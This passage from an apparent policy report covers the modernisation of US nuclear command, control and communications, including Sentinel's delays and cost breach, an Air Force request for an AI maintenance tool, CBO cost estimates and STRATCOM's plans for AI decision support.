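- **Misinterpreted warning.** American leaders take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, and respond to that.
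- **Loss of the damage-limitation window.** They had counted on being able to limit the harm from a Chinese nuclear strike, for instance by destroying missiles before launch, and fear that they will soon lose the means to do so.
- **Crisis instability.** They fear that they will soon be unable to retaliate at all, and feel pressure to act while they still can.

Acton thought that enemies would have strong reasons to attack shared satellites and that even a few losses could matter. As a first step, he proposed that governments make sure somebody considers these risks when planning wars and buying equipment.

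Others see an advantage in having nuclear and conventional forces share satellites. They argue that an enemy may leave a satellite alone if attacking it might bring a nuclear response, and this would also benefit the conventional forces that use it. If the satellites were separate, an enemy would know which ones it could safely attack. American policy draws on this logic. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review warned that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command and control. Defence officials still describe attacks on NC3 as highly escalatory.

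That is a disadvantage of separation, but the threat is hard to believe when the damage is small. A president is unlikely to start a nuclear war because someone jammed a satellite for an hour, and an enemy losing a conventional war might gamble on that. If it was wrong, the result would be the escalation Acton described. The threat would be more credible for a satellite that serves only nuclear forces, because an attack on it would almost certainly be aimed at those forces.

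Another objection is that separating the satellites would achieve little by itself, because the warning satellites and the E-4C would still be used in both nuclear and conventional war. Leaders would also have evidence besides the loss of one satellite, such as whether missiles were moving or radars had detected a launch. Nobody can test either side's claims against experience, because no country has attacked another's nuclear communications satellites in a war.

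ESS addresses part of Acton's concern, whatever the Space Force's reasons for the split. Defence officials, however, have also discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems more closely, and the Pentagon wants to make more use of commercial systems. Hays supports linking NC3 modernisation to the military's wider networks but insists that this must not weaken control of nuclear weapons.

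### Where machine learning would fit

The published requirements for the aircraft are conventional. The Air Force's budget documents for the E-4C and Looking Glass-Next, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, require hardening and communications and planning equipment that runs on modern computers. They also require a modular open design, with standard connections that let engineers change one part without redesigning the rest. The Navy's documents for the E-130J, quoted by Trevithick, list radios, encryption devices, generators and cooling. None of these passages mentions machine learning. GAO puts software at 3 percent of the E-130J's cost, or about $689 million.

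A modular design would make it easier to add machine learning later, and "planning" equipment is an obvious place for it. The Congressional Research Service's account of NC3 mentions AI only in a passage on human control, not in its descriptions of AEHF and ESS. STRATCOM has said that it wants to bring AI into nuclear systems, but this general aim does not specify a use for AI on a satellite or an aircraft. Analysts have made more definite proposals. Hays argues that successful modernisation must include AI to make the system more resilient, and Saltini and colleagues want AI to route messages around damage.

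The AEHF satellites hardly need machine learning to reroute messages. If six satellites form a ring, with each linked to its two neighbours, there are only two paths between any pair, and a simple rule can select one when the other fails. Larger networks have many more paths, but exact methods for finding the shortest one have existed since the 1950s. A machine-learning router might use a crowded network more efficiently, but it would have been trained mostly on everyday traffic, whereas launch orders, which must never be delayed or dropped, are the rarest messages on the network.

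Fault detection is more promising. Satellites constantly report their temperatures, voltages and fuel pressures, and software could learn the normal pattern and alert engineers when readings begin to drift from it. A false alarm would take up some of an engineer's time but would not affect a launch order. The same approach could help with maintenance of the aircraft, but four E-4Bs produce few failures of any one part to learn from, and some of that data will become obsolete when the airframes are replaced.

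Machine learning might also help operators work out why a link has failed. Jamming, a broken receiver and a nuclear explosion can all interrupt a signal. Operators would respond to jamming by changing the beam or frequency, to a broken receiver by switching to a spare, and to a nuclear explosion by sending the message by another route. They could collect many examples of faults and some of jamming, but they have almost none of nuclear effects on modern satellite links, because the United States and the Soviet Union last tested nuclear weapons at high altitude in 1962. They would therefore have to train the software on simulations of those effects.

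## Minuteman III launch centres and the delayed Sentinel

The land-based missile force receives its orders in 45 underground launch control centres on the northern plains. The centres control the Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that the Air Force first deployed in 1970 and expected to keep for ten years. Sentinel, the planned replacement for both the missiles and the launch centres, is years late. In July 2026 the Air Force asked companies how AI could help it maintain the old system in the meantime.

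### Inside the missile fields

Three bases, in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, each maintain 150 silos and 15 launch centres, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025). Of the 450 silos, 400 hold missiles. The silos are uncrewed and house only the missile and the machinery that keeps it ready to fire. Each launch centre controls ten silos through hardened underground cables and has two officers on duty at all times. Guards, a cook and a facilities manager work in the surrounding compound.

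Cables also connect the launch centres to one another. A launch normally takes commands from two centres, so that no crew can fire missiles on its own. If an attack destroys some centres, others in the same squadron can take over their missiles. If all are lost, an E-6B can take over by radio. The cables therefore matter for both positive and negative control.

Like NC3 as a whole, the launch centres combine newer parts with an old design. The underground capsules date from the 1960s. Terminals for SACCS, the network that used the floppy disks, arrived mostly in the 1980s. The main consoles, where crews monitor their missiles and change targets, are from the mid-1990s, and the Air Force added new satellite and very-low-frequency receivers in the 2000s.

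Officials told GAO that the missile was performing well. They were less sure about the ground electronics, where components such as diodes, resistors and capacitors could degrade to unacceptable levels.

### Why the ground costs more than expected

The Sentinel programme began in 2016, and development started in September 2020 with Northrop Grumman as the main contractor. General Cotton of STRATCOM told the Senate in 2024 that Sentinel would "replace every facet of the Minuteman III weapon system". The Air Force must replace more than 600 facilities in five states, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026).

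Breaking Defense listed new silos, modern cabling and easements, which are rights to use someone else's land, among the causes of Sentinel's rising cost. A factory can build hundreds of missiles to one design, but builders of silos and launch centres have to deal with the ground, roads and neighbours of each site, and the cables between sites cross other people's land.

The Air Force had hoped to avoid much of this work by putting new missiles into old silos and extending the life of many of the structures around them. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, reports that later analysis found that much of the infrastructure was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to build 450 new silos, one for each old one. It may have to buy land for up to 120 of them, and in October 2026 it began a new environmental study to supplement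 the one it had finished in 2023.

The Department of Defense attributed most of Sentinel's cost growth to the "command and launch segment", which covers the silos, the launch centres, and the staff, time and buildings needed to convert from Minuteman III to Sentinel. Air Force officials singled out the launch control facilities and the buried communications cables, according to the Congressional Research Service.

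Sentinel's cost is mainly evidence of how hard it is to rebuild old structures spread over five states, and weaker evidence of what modern command electronics cost. Most of a silo is there to protect a missile, and the published totals do not separate silos from launch centres, so they do not show how much of the money goes on command equipment. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) gives a price for the hardened links, though perhaps not all of them, and that $2 billion would be less than 2 percent of the programme's cost.

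### The cost breach and the restructuring

US law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a weapon's unit cost rises too far above its baseline. If the increase reaches 25 percent, the programme ends unless the Pentagon certifies that the programme is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force reported that Sentinel's unit cost had risen by 37 percent, to $162 million in 2020 dollars.

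In July 2024, the Pentagon's review put Sentinel's total cost at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate, which Federal Times' *Pentagon keeps commitment to Sentinel nuclear missile as costs balloon* gives as $77.7 billion. The expected delay grew from two years to at least three, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*.

William LaPlante, who had co-written the 2019 report on NC3 and was by then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified the programme. He found no cheaper alternative that would do the job, but he withdrew Sentinel's "Milestone B" approval, which allows a programme to enter full development, and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme.

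The review found three root causes: an unrealistic schedule, poor systems engineering that had left the basic design incomplete, and an ICBM industry that had withered. The industry withered partly because Minuteman was kept for so long, since companies lose the people and factories they need when they have no orders.

Officials said in July 2024 that regaining the approval could take 18 months, or until January 2026. In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) set a new target of the end of 2026, with a first operational capability in the early 2030s. One general, Dale White, now oversees both Sentinel and Minuteman III, along with other large programmes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Army Corps of Engineers has taken over some of the ground work from Northrop Grumman.

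GAO found that month that Sentinel relies heavily on software and that its development was going more slowly than planned. More than five years into development, the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software's design or the metrics for tracking its progress, and they were rewriting the delivery schedule. GAO put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. Programme officials replied that GAO's concerns were out of date, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026).

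The officials have since been able to show progress on hardware. In June, workers broke ground in western Nebraska on a corridor for Sentinel's utilities. By September, the contractor had stacked an inert missile upright on a test pad in California, and Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, gives an earlier date for the first flights than GAO does. But a stacked inert missile is little evidence of progress on software, which was already a problem before the cost breach. Losey (2023), in *Next-gen nuclear missile rollout slips on supply chain, software woes*, reported software problems along with shortages of staff and parts.

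The cost estimate has also been delayed. White said in February that it would come at the end of the year, but in April he told a Senate hearing that it would be complete in the summer, as Salem (2026) reported in *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new figures were still not ready. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* quoted White telling reporters that month that the ground segment had "really turned the corner", and said that the Pentagon might renew the approval in December. On 5 December the renewal was near but had not yet happened, according to Wolfe (2026) in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*.

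### An eighty-year-old missile system

Before the breach, the Air Force planned to keep the whole Minuteman III force until 2030, and then draw it down as Sentinel arrived. It is now studying how to keep Minuteman in service until 2050. The dates under discussion in GAO's two reports give these ages, counted from the first deployment in 1970:

| Year | Years since first deployment | What the date marks |
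|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 | End of the original planned service life |
| 2030 | 60 | Start of the drawdown under the old plan |
| 2036 | 66 | Retirement under the old plan |
| 2045 | 75 | Year through which flight tests must now continue |
| 2050 | 80 | Latest retirement date under study |

According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging*, the oldest missiles could approach 80 years of service. That figure is the age of the missile type. Few of the most important components are that old, because the Air Force has renewed large parts of the missiles through several life extensions.

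The Minuteman programme office considers it feasible to keep the missile in service until 2050, but only if some subsystems are overhauled. In its *Minuteman III (MMIII) Guidance Study Data Call* (May 2026), the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center asked companies how they could keep the guidance system working until then. Singsit (2026) reports a later award for engineering support across the ICBM programmes, including Sentinel, in *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract*.

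The shortage of parts also limits flight testing. Each test uses up a missile but provides critical data on the ageing force's reliability and accuracy. In March 2020 the defence secretary allowed the Air Force to conduct fewer tests each year to save parts. The Air Force will therefore know less about the missiles as they get older, when it has more reason to test them. In 2025 GAO found no plan for tests after 2030 and recommended one, along with a full plan for managing the risks of the transition. The Air Force accepted both recommendations, but in February 2026 GAO reported that the Air Force still had no risk plan.

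### The request for a maintenance tool

The press reports of 2026 are based on the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, notice number FA820727RRFI1. A request for information is an early step in which the government asks companies what they could supply. This one offers no contract or money. The Air Force published it on 24 July. Press reports in August gave a deadline that month, but the listing now gives 8 October, so the Air Force probably extended the deadline.

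The Minuteman programme keeps its data in "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems", ranging from local hard drives to shared networks, according to an Air Force notice quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). Staff have to search these systems by hand to work out, for example, when a part may need replacing. Earlier attempts to bring the data together failed "due to a range of challenges", which the notice does not appear to have specified.

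The Air Force wants an AI agent, meaning software that can carry out a multi-step task without instructions for each step. It would collect design drawings, maintenance data and other records and present them in a single interface in near real time. Users could query the data and see the results as charts or diagrams. The contractor would have to reduce the work of compiling data by an agreed, measurable amount.

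The tool would have no part in launching or operating the missiles. In its first phase it would handle only controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The Air Force might later add material up to the secret level.

The Pentagon also awarded a $31 million contract to Air, formerly called Govini, to find current and future gaps in the ICBM force's supply chain. It is unclear how Air's software would work with the new tool.

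Some of this work needs no machine learning. If two databases use the same part numbers, ordinary software can join them. A separate Air Force notice, *US Air Force RFI*, describes a classified maintenance record system for NC3 equipment, and a good system would be useful even without AI. Machine learning helps where the records are untidy. One technician may have written "power supply" where another gave a part number, and a drawing may exist only as a scan. A language model can often tell that such records refer to the same thing, which would be hard to do with hand-written rules.

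### From a late replacement to a demand for software

A hypothetical part helps show how Sentinel's delay leads to the request for AI. Suppose that each of the 450 silos contains one circuit card that nobody makes any more, that 2 percent of the cards fail each year, and that the Air Force has 100 spares. It would then need nine replacements a year. From 2026 to 2036 it would use 90, so the spares would outlast the old retirement date. By 2050 it would need 216 and be 116 short.

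Software cannot supply those 116 cards, but it could show the shortfall years ahead, while a company might still be able to make them. It might also find spares listed under an old number. If it could predict which cards were likely to fail, technicians could visit the silos with those cards first and avoid some breakdowns.

The Air Force has not clearly asked for failure prediction. The published descriptions cover gathering, querying, assessing and displaying data, and forecasting would probably have to wait until the records were in order.

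This is the clearest case in NC3 of age creating a demand for machine learning. As the system ages, its upkeep depends more on scarce parts and on records made decades ago. Age is only part of the explanation, though. Airlines use similar software to predict faults in new aircraft, and a better-run programme would not have spread its data over 60 systems. The demand also comes as much from Sentinel's delay as from Minuteman's age, since the same spares would have been enough had Sentinel arrived on schedule. The demand is for help with maintenance, and a shortage of circuit cards gives the Air Force no reason to use AI in the launch centres.

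The tool would be a software layer over old equipment. If it works well, it may reduce the pressure to finish Sentinel, although even the programme office expects to need to replace whole subsystems by 2050.

### Bad records and missed faults

An AI tool would reproduce any errors in the records. Technicians may have entered a repair under the wrong silo or never recorded it, and two versions of a part may share a number although only one fits. Software that merges such records could report 40 usable spares when there are 20. Staff who compile data by hand from 60 systems sometimes notice that two sources disagree, but they might miss this if they saw only the merged result. The tool should therefore show the original record behind each answer and flag conflicts instead of silently resolving them. Staff can also verify the number of spares by counting them in the warehouse.

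If the earlier efforts failed because offices would not share data or because contractors owned the drawings, a better model will not help.

Predicting failures is harder than finding records, because there are few failures to learn from. In the example above, ten years of data would contain about 90 failed cards, none of them 70 years old. A component can work steadily for decades and then start to fail quickly as its materials break down, and software trained only on data from the steady period would probably predict that it will continue. Engineers can partly make up for the missing data by ageing some components with heat, or by taking a few from the silos and testing them until they break.

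False alarms could also make the shortage of spares much worse, even if the software is right about most cards. Suppose it correctly flags eight of the nine cards that will fail this year, but also flags 5 percent of the 441 good ones, which is 22 cards. If technicians threw away every flagged card, they would use 31 spares a year, counting the failure the software missed, and the 100 spares would last about three years instead of eleven. Technicians could avoid this by testing each flagged card on a bench and putting the good ones back into stock.

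A missed fault in equipment that runs all the time, such as a silo's air conditioning or the link that reports a missile's condition, usually becomes apparent within hours. Equipment that works only in a launch may stay broken until somebody tests it, so the Air Force would be unwise to let a forecast replace its scheduled inspections. The remaining inspections are more important because the Air Force has been conserving flight tests since 2020.

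The Air Force could test the forecasts before relying on them. It could give the software records up to 2015 and check whether it predicts the failures of the following ten years, then run it alongside the existing maintenance schedule for a year or two. Missile warning can't be tested this way because there are no past attacks to test against. Maintenance staff also have days or weeks to decide and can usually undo a mistake.

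A mistake would be harder to undo if the tool wrongly reported that a substitute capacitor was suitable and technicians fitted it in all 450 silos. Fitting it in a few silos first, and waiting to see how it performed, would limit the damage. The tool's output would also be a security risk, because a list of every weak part in the force would be more useful to an enemy than any one of the 60 systems it came from. Unclassified records can reveal secrets when combined, so the Air Force may have to classify the output more highly than its sources.

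## The 2018 decision to put one commander in charge of the whole system

The Minuteman programme's 60 disconnected data systems are a small example of a problem found throughout NC3. The armed services, regional commands and Pentagon agencies bought its roughly 250 systems separately, each on its own schedule, and for decades nobody was in charge of the whole. In July 2018 the Pentagon put the commander of STRATCOM in charge. The commander can specify what the system should do and how its parts should fit together, but the services still buy most of the parts.

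### Many buyers, one message

An order to a bomber crew may have to pass through a conferencing system, a satellite and a terminal on the aircraft, each supplied by a different programme. An undated item in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a GAO review of seven NC3 programmes, six of which carry messages: a very-low-frequency receiver, two kinds of terminal, an upgrade to Minuteman communications, an air-to-ground network and a voice-conferencing system for the president. GAO found that later stages of some NC3 programmes had no funding. When one link is late, money spent on the others does less good. For years, for example, the AEHF satellites lacked terminals that could use their higher data rates.

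The services also have little reason to put these links first, because one service can pay for a link while another gets much of the benefit. The Air Force paid for satellites that carry orders to Navy submarines, and the Navy flies the aircraft that can launch Air Force missiles.

Congress and the Air Force had each tried to deal with this earlier. In the defence act for fiscal 2014, Congress created a council to oversee the national leadership's communications systems, including NC3. In 2015 the Air Force put its own share of NC3 under Air Force Global Strike Command. The command says this share is about 70 percent of the systems, and it has set up a centre to maintain and modernise them. But still nobody was responsible for how the Air Force's systems worked with everyone else's.

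### What the commander can decide

Jim Mattis, then the defence secretary, ordered a months-long review because of concern that NC3 had no integrated governance, according to ExecutiveGov's *John Hyten to Oversee Nuclear Command, Control, Comms Systems*. On 13 July 2018 General Hyten told a conference that Mattis had made him solely responsible for overseeing NC3, Inside Defense reported. The Mitchell Institute, which hosted the conference, published its report on modernising NC3 seven months later.

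Accounts of the new powers differ. Deptula and colleagues wrote that the "NC3 enterprise lead" had responsibility and authority for operations, modernisation, design requirements, engineering and integration. STRATCOM's spokeswoman described a narrower set of "increased responsibilities" for operations, requirements and systems engineering. Neither list includes budgets or purchasing. Deptula and colleagues also expected STRATCOM to need the cooperation of others in government, which suggests that it could not give them orders.

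Events since then suggest that the services kept control of the money. The Air Force still writes the budget requests for replacing SACCS, and the Air Force and Navy have each bought their own command aircraft. The aircraft are a good test of the enterprise lead's influence. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* (2019) describes a plan in the Pentagon's 2019 budget for a single fleet of similar aircraft to do all the nuclear command jobs. Hyten became enterprise lead a few months after that budget came out, yet there are now three programmes. In 2025, after the Navy had signed a contract for an aircraft without the Looking Glass mission, General Cotton of STRATCOM said that a study was still under way to help decide that mission's future. Separate aircraft may well be the better choice, but the commander seems to have been adapting to the Navy's decision more than directing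 it.

To do the new job, STRATCOM set up the NC3 Enterprise Center, which reached its first operational milestone on 3 April 2019. U.S. Strategic Command's *USSTRATCOM announces initial operational capability of NC3 Enterprise Center* quotes the deputy commander, Vice Admiral David Kriete, on an architecture that would "serve the nation for decades to come". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM’s New NC3 Center Reaches First Milestone* reports that the centre had to keep the current systems running, design and field replacements within ten years, and improve how commanders plan for and direct the forces.

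The ten-year goal would have to be met by 2029, but the Pentagon does not expect to finish replacing SACCS, the E-4B or the E-6B until later. The centre therefore cannot meet it for several of the main replacements.

Hays concludes that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations, even with an enterprise lead and a centre. That seems right, but taking the money from the services would have drawbacks. The Navy knows how to run aircraft and the Space Force knows how to run satellites, and a headquarters in Nebraska would need years to build the same expertise.

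### Oversight by Congress and GAO

In the conference report on the fiscal 2019 defence act, members of Congress wrote that they expected the 2018 decision to bring "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making", according to the Congressional Research Service. Five years later, in the act for fiscal 2024, Congress created a "unified major force program" for NC3, a budget category that gathers spending on one mission from across the Pentagon. It also required a yearly assessment of the NC3 budget. Members can now see more easily whether the services are neglecting NC3, but the budget category does not in itself let STRATCOM move money between programmes.

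The law also requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 could withstand a cyberattack. A review of the whole system makes sense because an attacker will look for the weakest part, whichever service owns it. In the fiscal 2022 act, Congress also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning network, partly to prevent cyber intrusions that might lead to unauthorised or accidental use. The fiscal 2024 act required the Pentagon to build its cyber defences for NC3 around actual threats.

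Since 2018, GAO has continued to find problems in individual programmes, including the delays to Sentinel and the E-130J, the E-130J's rigid requirements and the lack of a long-term cost estimate for the low-orbit warning satellites. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO identified possible cost and schedule problems in some NC3 programmes in its annual weapons assessment of June 2025, and it has recommended that the Pentagon give Congress more information on the cost and schedule of some systems.

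STRATCOM could address the problems with requirements, since setting them is part of its job, but the rest are mostly up to the services. Some would have arisen under any management, because no enterprise lead could have made Sentinel's silos cheap to build.

### From $56 billion to $154 billion

CBO provides the best public measure of the whole effort. It usually estimates the ten-year cost of US nuclear forces every two years, and its figure for NC3 covers running, maintaining and modernising the systems, including those for early warning. CBO starts from the Pentagon's budget plans and extends them, without adjusting for inflation. It counts only half the cost of the low-orbit warning satellites, because they also serve missile defence.

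| Published | Years covered | NC3 estimate | Change from previous edition | Change within the years both editions cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014–2023 | $56 billion | | |
| 2015 | 2015–2024 | $52 billion | −$4 billion | Not given |
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | $58 billion | +$7 billion (rounded separately) | Not given |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | $77 billion | +$19 billion | +$11 billion |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | $94 billion | +$17 billion | +$6 billion |
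| 2023 | 2023–2032 | $117 billion | +$23 billion | +$12 billion |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | $154 billion | +$37 billion | +$29 billion |

The series starts with CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (2013). The estimate has fallen only once, in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2015 to 2024* (2015), after the Pentagon changed its plans for communications satellites and decided to cut headquarters staff. It began to rise with *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2026* (2017), which included early plans to replace the E-4B and improve the SBIRS warning satellites. The 2019 edition added the single aircraft fleet and new satellites for warning and communications. In *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2021 to 2030* (2021), the increase came mainly from a larger request for the next warning satellites. CBO (2023) included the low- and medium-orbit warning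 networks for the first time. By CBO (2025), the plans for those networks were firmer, and work on the new aircraft and communications satellites was speeding up.

Part of the rise would have happened even if no plans had changed. Each recent edition drops two early years and adds two later ones, which cost more because prices have risen and programmes have moved from early development towards production. CBO separates this effect by comparing the eight years that consecutive editions share. The estimate rose by $96 billion from the 2017 edition to the 2025 edition. Changes within the shared years account for $58 billion (60 percent) of that rise, and the later years account for the other $38 billion.

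CBO estimates the effect of inflation only for nuclear forces as a whole, but its figures allow a rough estimate for NC3. In the 2025 edition, the two years that dropped out had cost $109 billion for all nuclear forces, and inflation added about 25 percent, or $27 billion, to the two that replaced them. NC3 made up roughly $23 billion of the dropped years, so at the same rate inflation accounts for perhaps $6 billion of its $37 billion rise. About $2 billion comes from programmes reaching more expensive stages, and the remaining $29 billion from new or costlier plans. By the same method, inflation accounts for very roughly $15 billion of the whole $96 billion.

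The cost of early warning has grown fastest. Between the 2015 and 2025 editions, its ten-year cost rose from $19 billion to $78 billion, while command and control rose from $12 billion to $35 billion and communications from $20 billion to $41 billion. More than half of the NC3 increase is therefore in early warning, which the Space Force is redesigning to cope with new missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Age better explains the spending on aircraft.

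Deptula and colleagues called NC3 the least costly part of nuclear modernisation. In CBO's 2025 figures, NC3 costs more than land-based missiles ($140 billion) or bombers ($65 billion). The comparison is not quite fair, because CBO includes running costs, counts only a quarter of the cost of most bombers and leaves out much of Sentinel's overrun. But modernising NC3 costs $79 billion even without running costs, more than the $72 billion for rebuilding the nuclear weapons factories and laboratories.

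The $154 billion also excludes any cost overruns. CBO calculates that if the Pentagon's nuclear programmes overrun as similar ones have in the past, they will cost about 14 percent more than planned. For NC3 that would be another $21 billion.

### Replacing the parts or redesigning the whole

The Pentagon uses "sustainment" to mean upgrading a system bit by bit and "modernisation" to mean refurbishing the whole system or producing a new version, according to CBO's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046*. Both terms apply to one system at a time, but a redesign of NC3 would change how 250 systems connect. No single service is responsible for that, which is the clearest reason for having an enterprise lead.

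Replacing systems one by one is easier to manage. Congress can fund each replacement separately, and a delay in one programme mostly doesn't hold up the others. Engineers can also keep the old equipment running until they have shown that the new equipment works. But each new part has to fit the old arrangement. A new terminal must handle the old message formats, and if the network changes ten years later, engineers have to modify the terminal again.

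A redesign could give all the systems common data formats, add more routes for each message and remove duplicate equipment, but many programmes would have to be ready at the same time. If a new architecture needed ten programmes, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being on time, the chance of all ten being on time would be only about 11 percent. The 80 percent figure is optimistic, given the record of the aircraft, terminals and missiles.

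Officials have said they want a new architecture but have given few details. Cotton told Congress in April 2025 that STRATCOM was assessing the whole NC3 enterprise and that next-generation capabilities were in development. Frank Calvelli, then in charge of buying space systems for the Air Force, was more specific in May 2024, when he called the Next-Gen OPIR satellites a "bridge" to a larger and more resilient warning network in lower orbits. In other words, the Space Force would first replace the old satellites with similar ones, which would give it time to build a different design.

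STRATCOM could encourage the same approach elsewhere by setting common standards for how systems connect, so that each replacement moves NC3 towards the new design. This suits a commander who controls requirements but not money. But it works only if the standards are set before the services sign their contracts, and the services have already signed the main ones for the E-4C, the E-130J and the first new communications satellites. The E-4C's modular design should help.

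### Links to the conventional network

Hays argues that NC3 modernisation must also align with wider initiatives, including Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services and of allies.

There is a good military reason for this. A nuclear crisis would probably grow out of a conventional war, and the president's advisers would need to follow both. If a warning radar stopped working, for instance, they would want to know at once whether conventional fighting nearby could explain it.

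CJADC2 becomes more useful as it connects more people and equipment and as engineers can update it faster, while NC3 needs few points of entry and thoroughly tested changes. NC3 can send missile warnings to conventional commanders without letting them alter what NORAD sees, but bringing battlefield data into a nuclear command post means relying on sensors and software that were not built to nuclear standards.

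CJADC2 is also unsettled. Hays cites an April 2025 GAO report on defence command and control whose title includes "Further Progress Hinges on Establishing a Comprehensive Framework". If the wider network still lacks such a framework, NC3's designers would be building links to something that may change before they finish.

### Why a redesign leaves more room for machine learning

When engineers replace one part of the old design, the new part must accept the same data and produce the same kind of result. It can use machine learning, as the clutter filter of a warning satellite might, but the software receives only the data that passes through that part. In a redesigned system with common formats, software could compare data from many parts at once. It might detect that a satellite link, a ground station and a power supply were all failing in a pattern that suggested sabotage. A redesign also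 creates new tasks, such as choosing among hundreds of possible routes for a message.

Those possibilities make it hard to certify. Examiners can test a like-for-like replacement by feeding the same recorded messages to the old and new equipment and checking that the results match. A new function has no old equipment for comparison, so examiners must first agree on what the right result is.

The number of possible connections also grows quickly, and 250 systems form 31,125 pairs. In the old design, most of these pairs have no direct link, which limits how far a fault or an intruder can get. If a common network could join any two systems, engineers would have to block most of those connections and prove that the blocks hold.

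Machine-learning software creates more work for examiners whenever a system it draws on changes. If it draws on 20 systems and each gets an update every two years, ten changes a year might alter its behaviour. Examiners would have to repeat many of their tests each time or hold back updates to those systems.

Buying such software would be awkward too. A contractor can promise that a radio will work because it builds the whole radio, but it can't easily promise the accuracy of software that depends on data from 20 systems belonging to several services and built by other companies. Someone in government would have to obtain the data, decide who may use it and take responsibility if a change to one system made the software worse. STRATCOM is the obvious candidate, but the services hold the contracts.

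## Strategic Command's plans for AI in planning and decision support

The military services buy most of the equipment, but STRATCOM writes the nuclear war plans, and its commander would advise the president during an attack. STRATCOM's public plans for AI mostly concern this planning and advisory work. Software that sorts reports or compares plans can run on modern computers at headquarters while old radios and launch consoles stay in use, so the age of NC3 affects this software mainly through the data the old equipment supplies.

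### What the commanders have said

General Cotton gave the fullest account in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, delivered in Omaha on 28 October 2024 (Cotton, 2024). He said that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled, "human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. He wanted staff to do less "hand-jamming", or typing in data by hand, and to rely more on machines for analysis and display.

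Cotton named two obstacles, incompatible data formats and the long wait for "authority to operate", the security approval that software needs before it can run on a government network. He also asked the offices that own data to share it. Old equipment contributes to the format problem, but slow approval would delay new software just as much on new computers.

In the same speech he called for research into the risks, including "emergent and unexpected behaviors" and errors that cascade from one model to another. He also mentioned the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions, which could happen if, for example, an analyst drafted a report with a language model and it reached a nuclear planner who did not know a model had been used.

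A few weeks later Cotton tried to calm fears about automatic launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* quoted him as saying that STRATCOM did not have and never would have a WOPR, the computer that controls US nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

In written testimony from March 2025, quoted by Hays, Cotton promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Saltini and colleagues note that this was the first STRATCOM posture statement with a section on NC3 and AI, and they report that Cotton called AI "central" to modernisation. The passage in Hays is more tentative. It describes opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which implies that most of the adoption was still to come.

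Cotton also said in his testimony that STRATCOM needed data scientists with AI expertise. At the hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), he did not mention AI in his opening remarks. Under questioning, he told senators that civilians made up about 65 percent of his headquarters and that he was under a hiring freeze, though he could ask for waivers. He had already conceded in Omaha that the military could not match industry salaries.

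*War Department Continues Nuclear Modernization* (Vergun, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Major General Brandon Parker, STRATCOM's director of global operations, described a modernised NC3 with data analytics, automation, machine learning and AI "to aid operators". The wording is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence about particular tools.

Admiral Correll, Cotton's successor, has been franker about progress. In August 2026 he told STRATCOM's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI while replacing missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3 (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*). At a conference in Tampa that month he named more specific uses: spotting patterns that leaders have missed, flagging early signs of change, and modelling missions in wargames. But he said the country was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*). He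 said too many programmes never matured and agencies still kept intelligence to themselves, which was much the same complaint about data that Cotton had made two years earlier.

### Plans, money and working tools

These speeches are good evidence of what STRATCOM wants but contain little about what it has bought. Congress gave the command $593.8 million for its operations in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does not list a separate amount for AI. The services pay for other capabilities on STRATCOM's behalf, so money for AI could also be in their budgets. Cotton did mention that university-affiliated research centres were already helping to make data more accessible and that a new division was looking for technologies to use in intelligence work.

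The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media. Its Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses AI to find objects in surveillance imagery. Neither is a nuclear planning tool, although their output could reach nuclear planners. STRATCOM has not publicly named an AI tool that its staff use to revise nuclear plans or prepare options for the president. It may have classified ones, but Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

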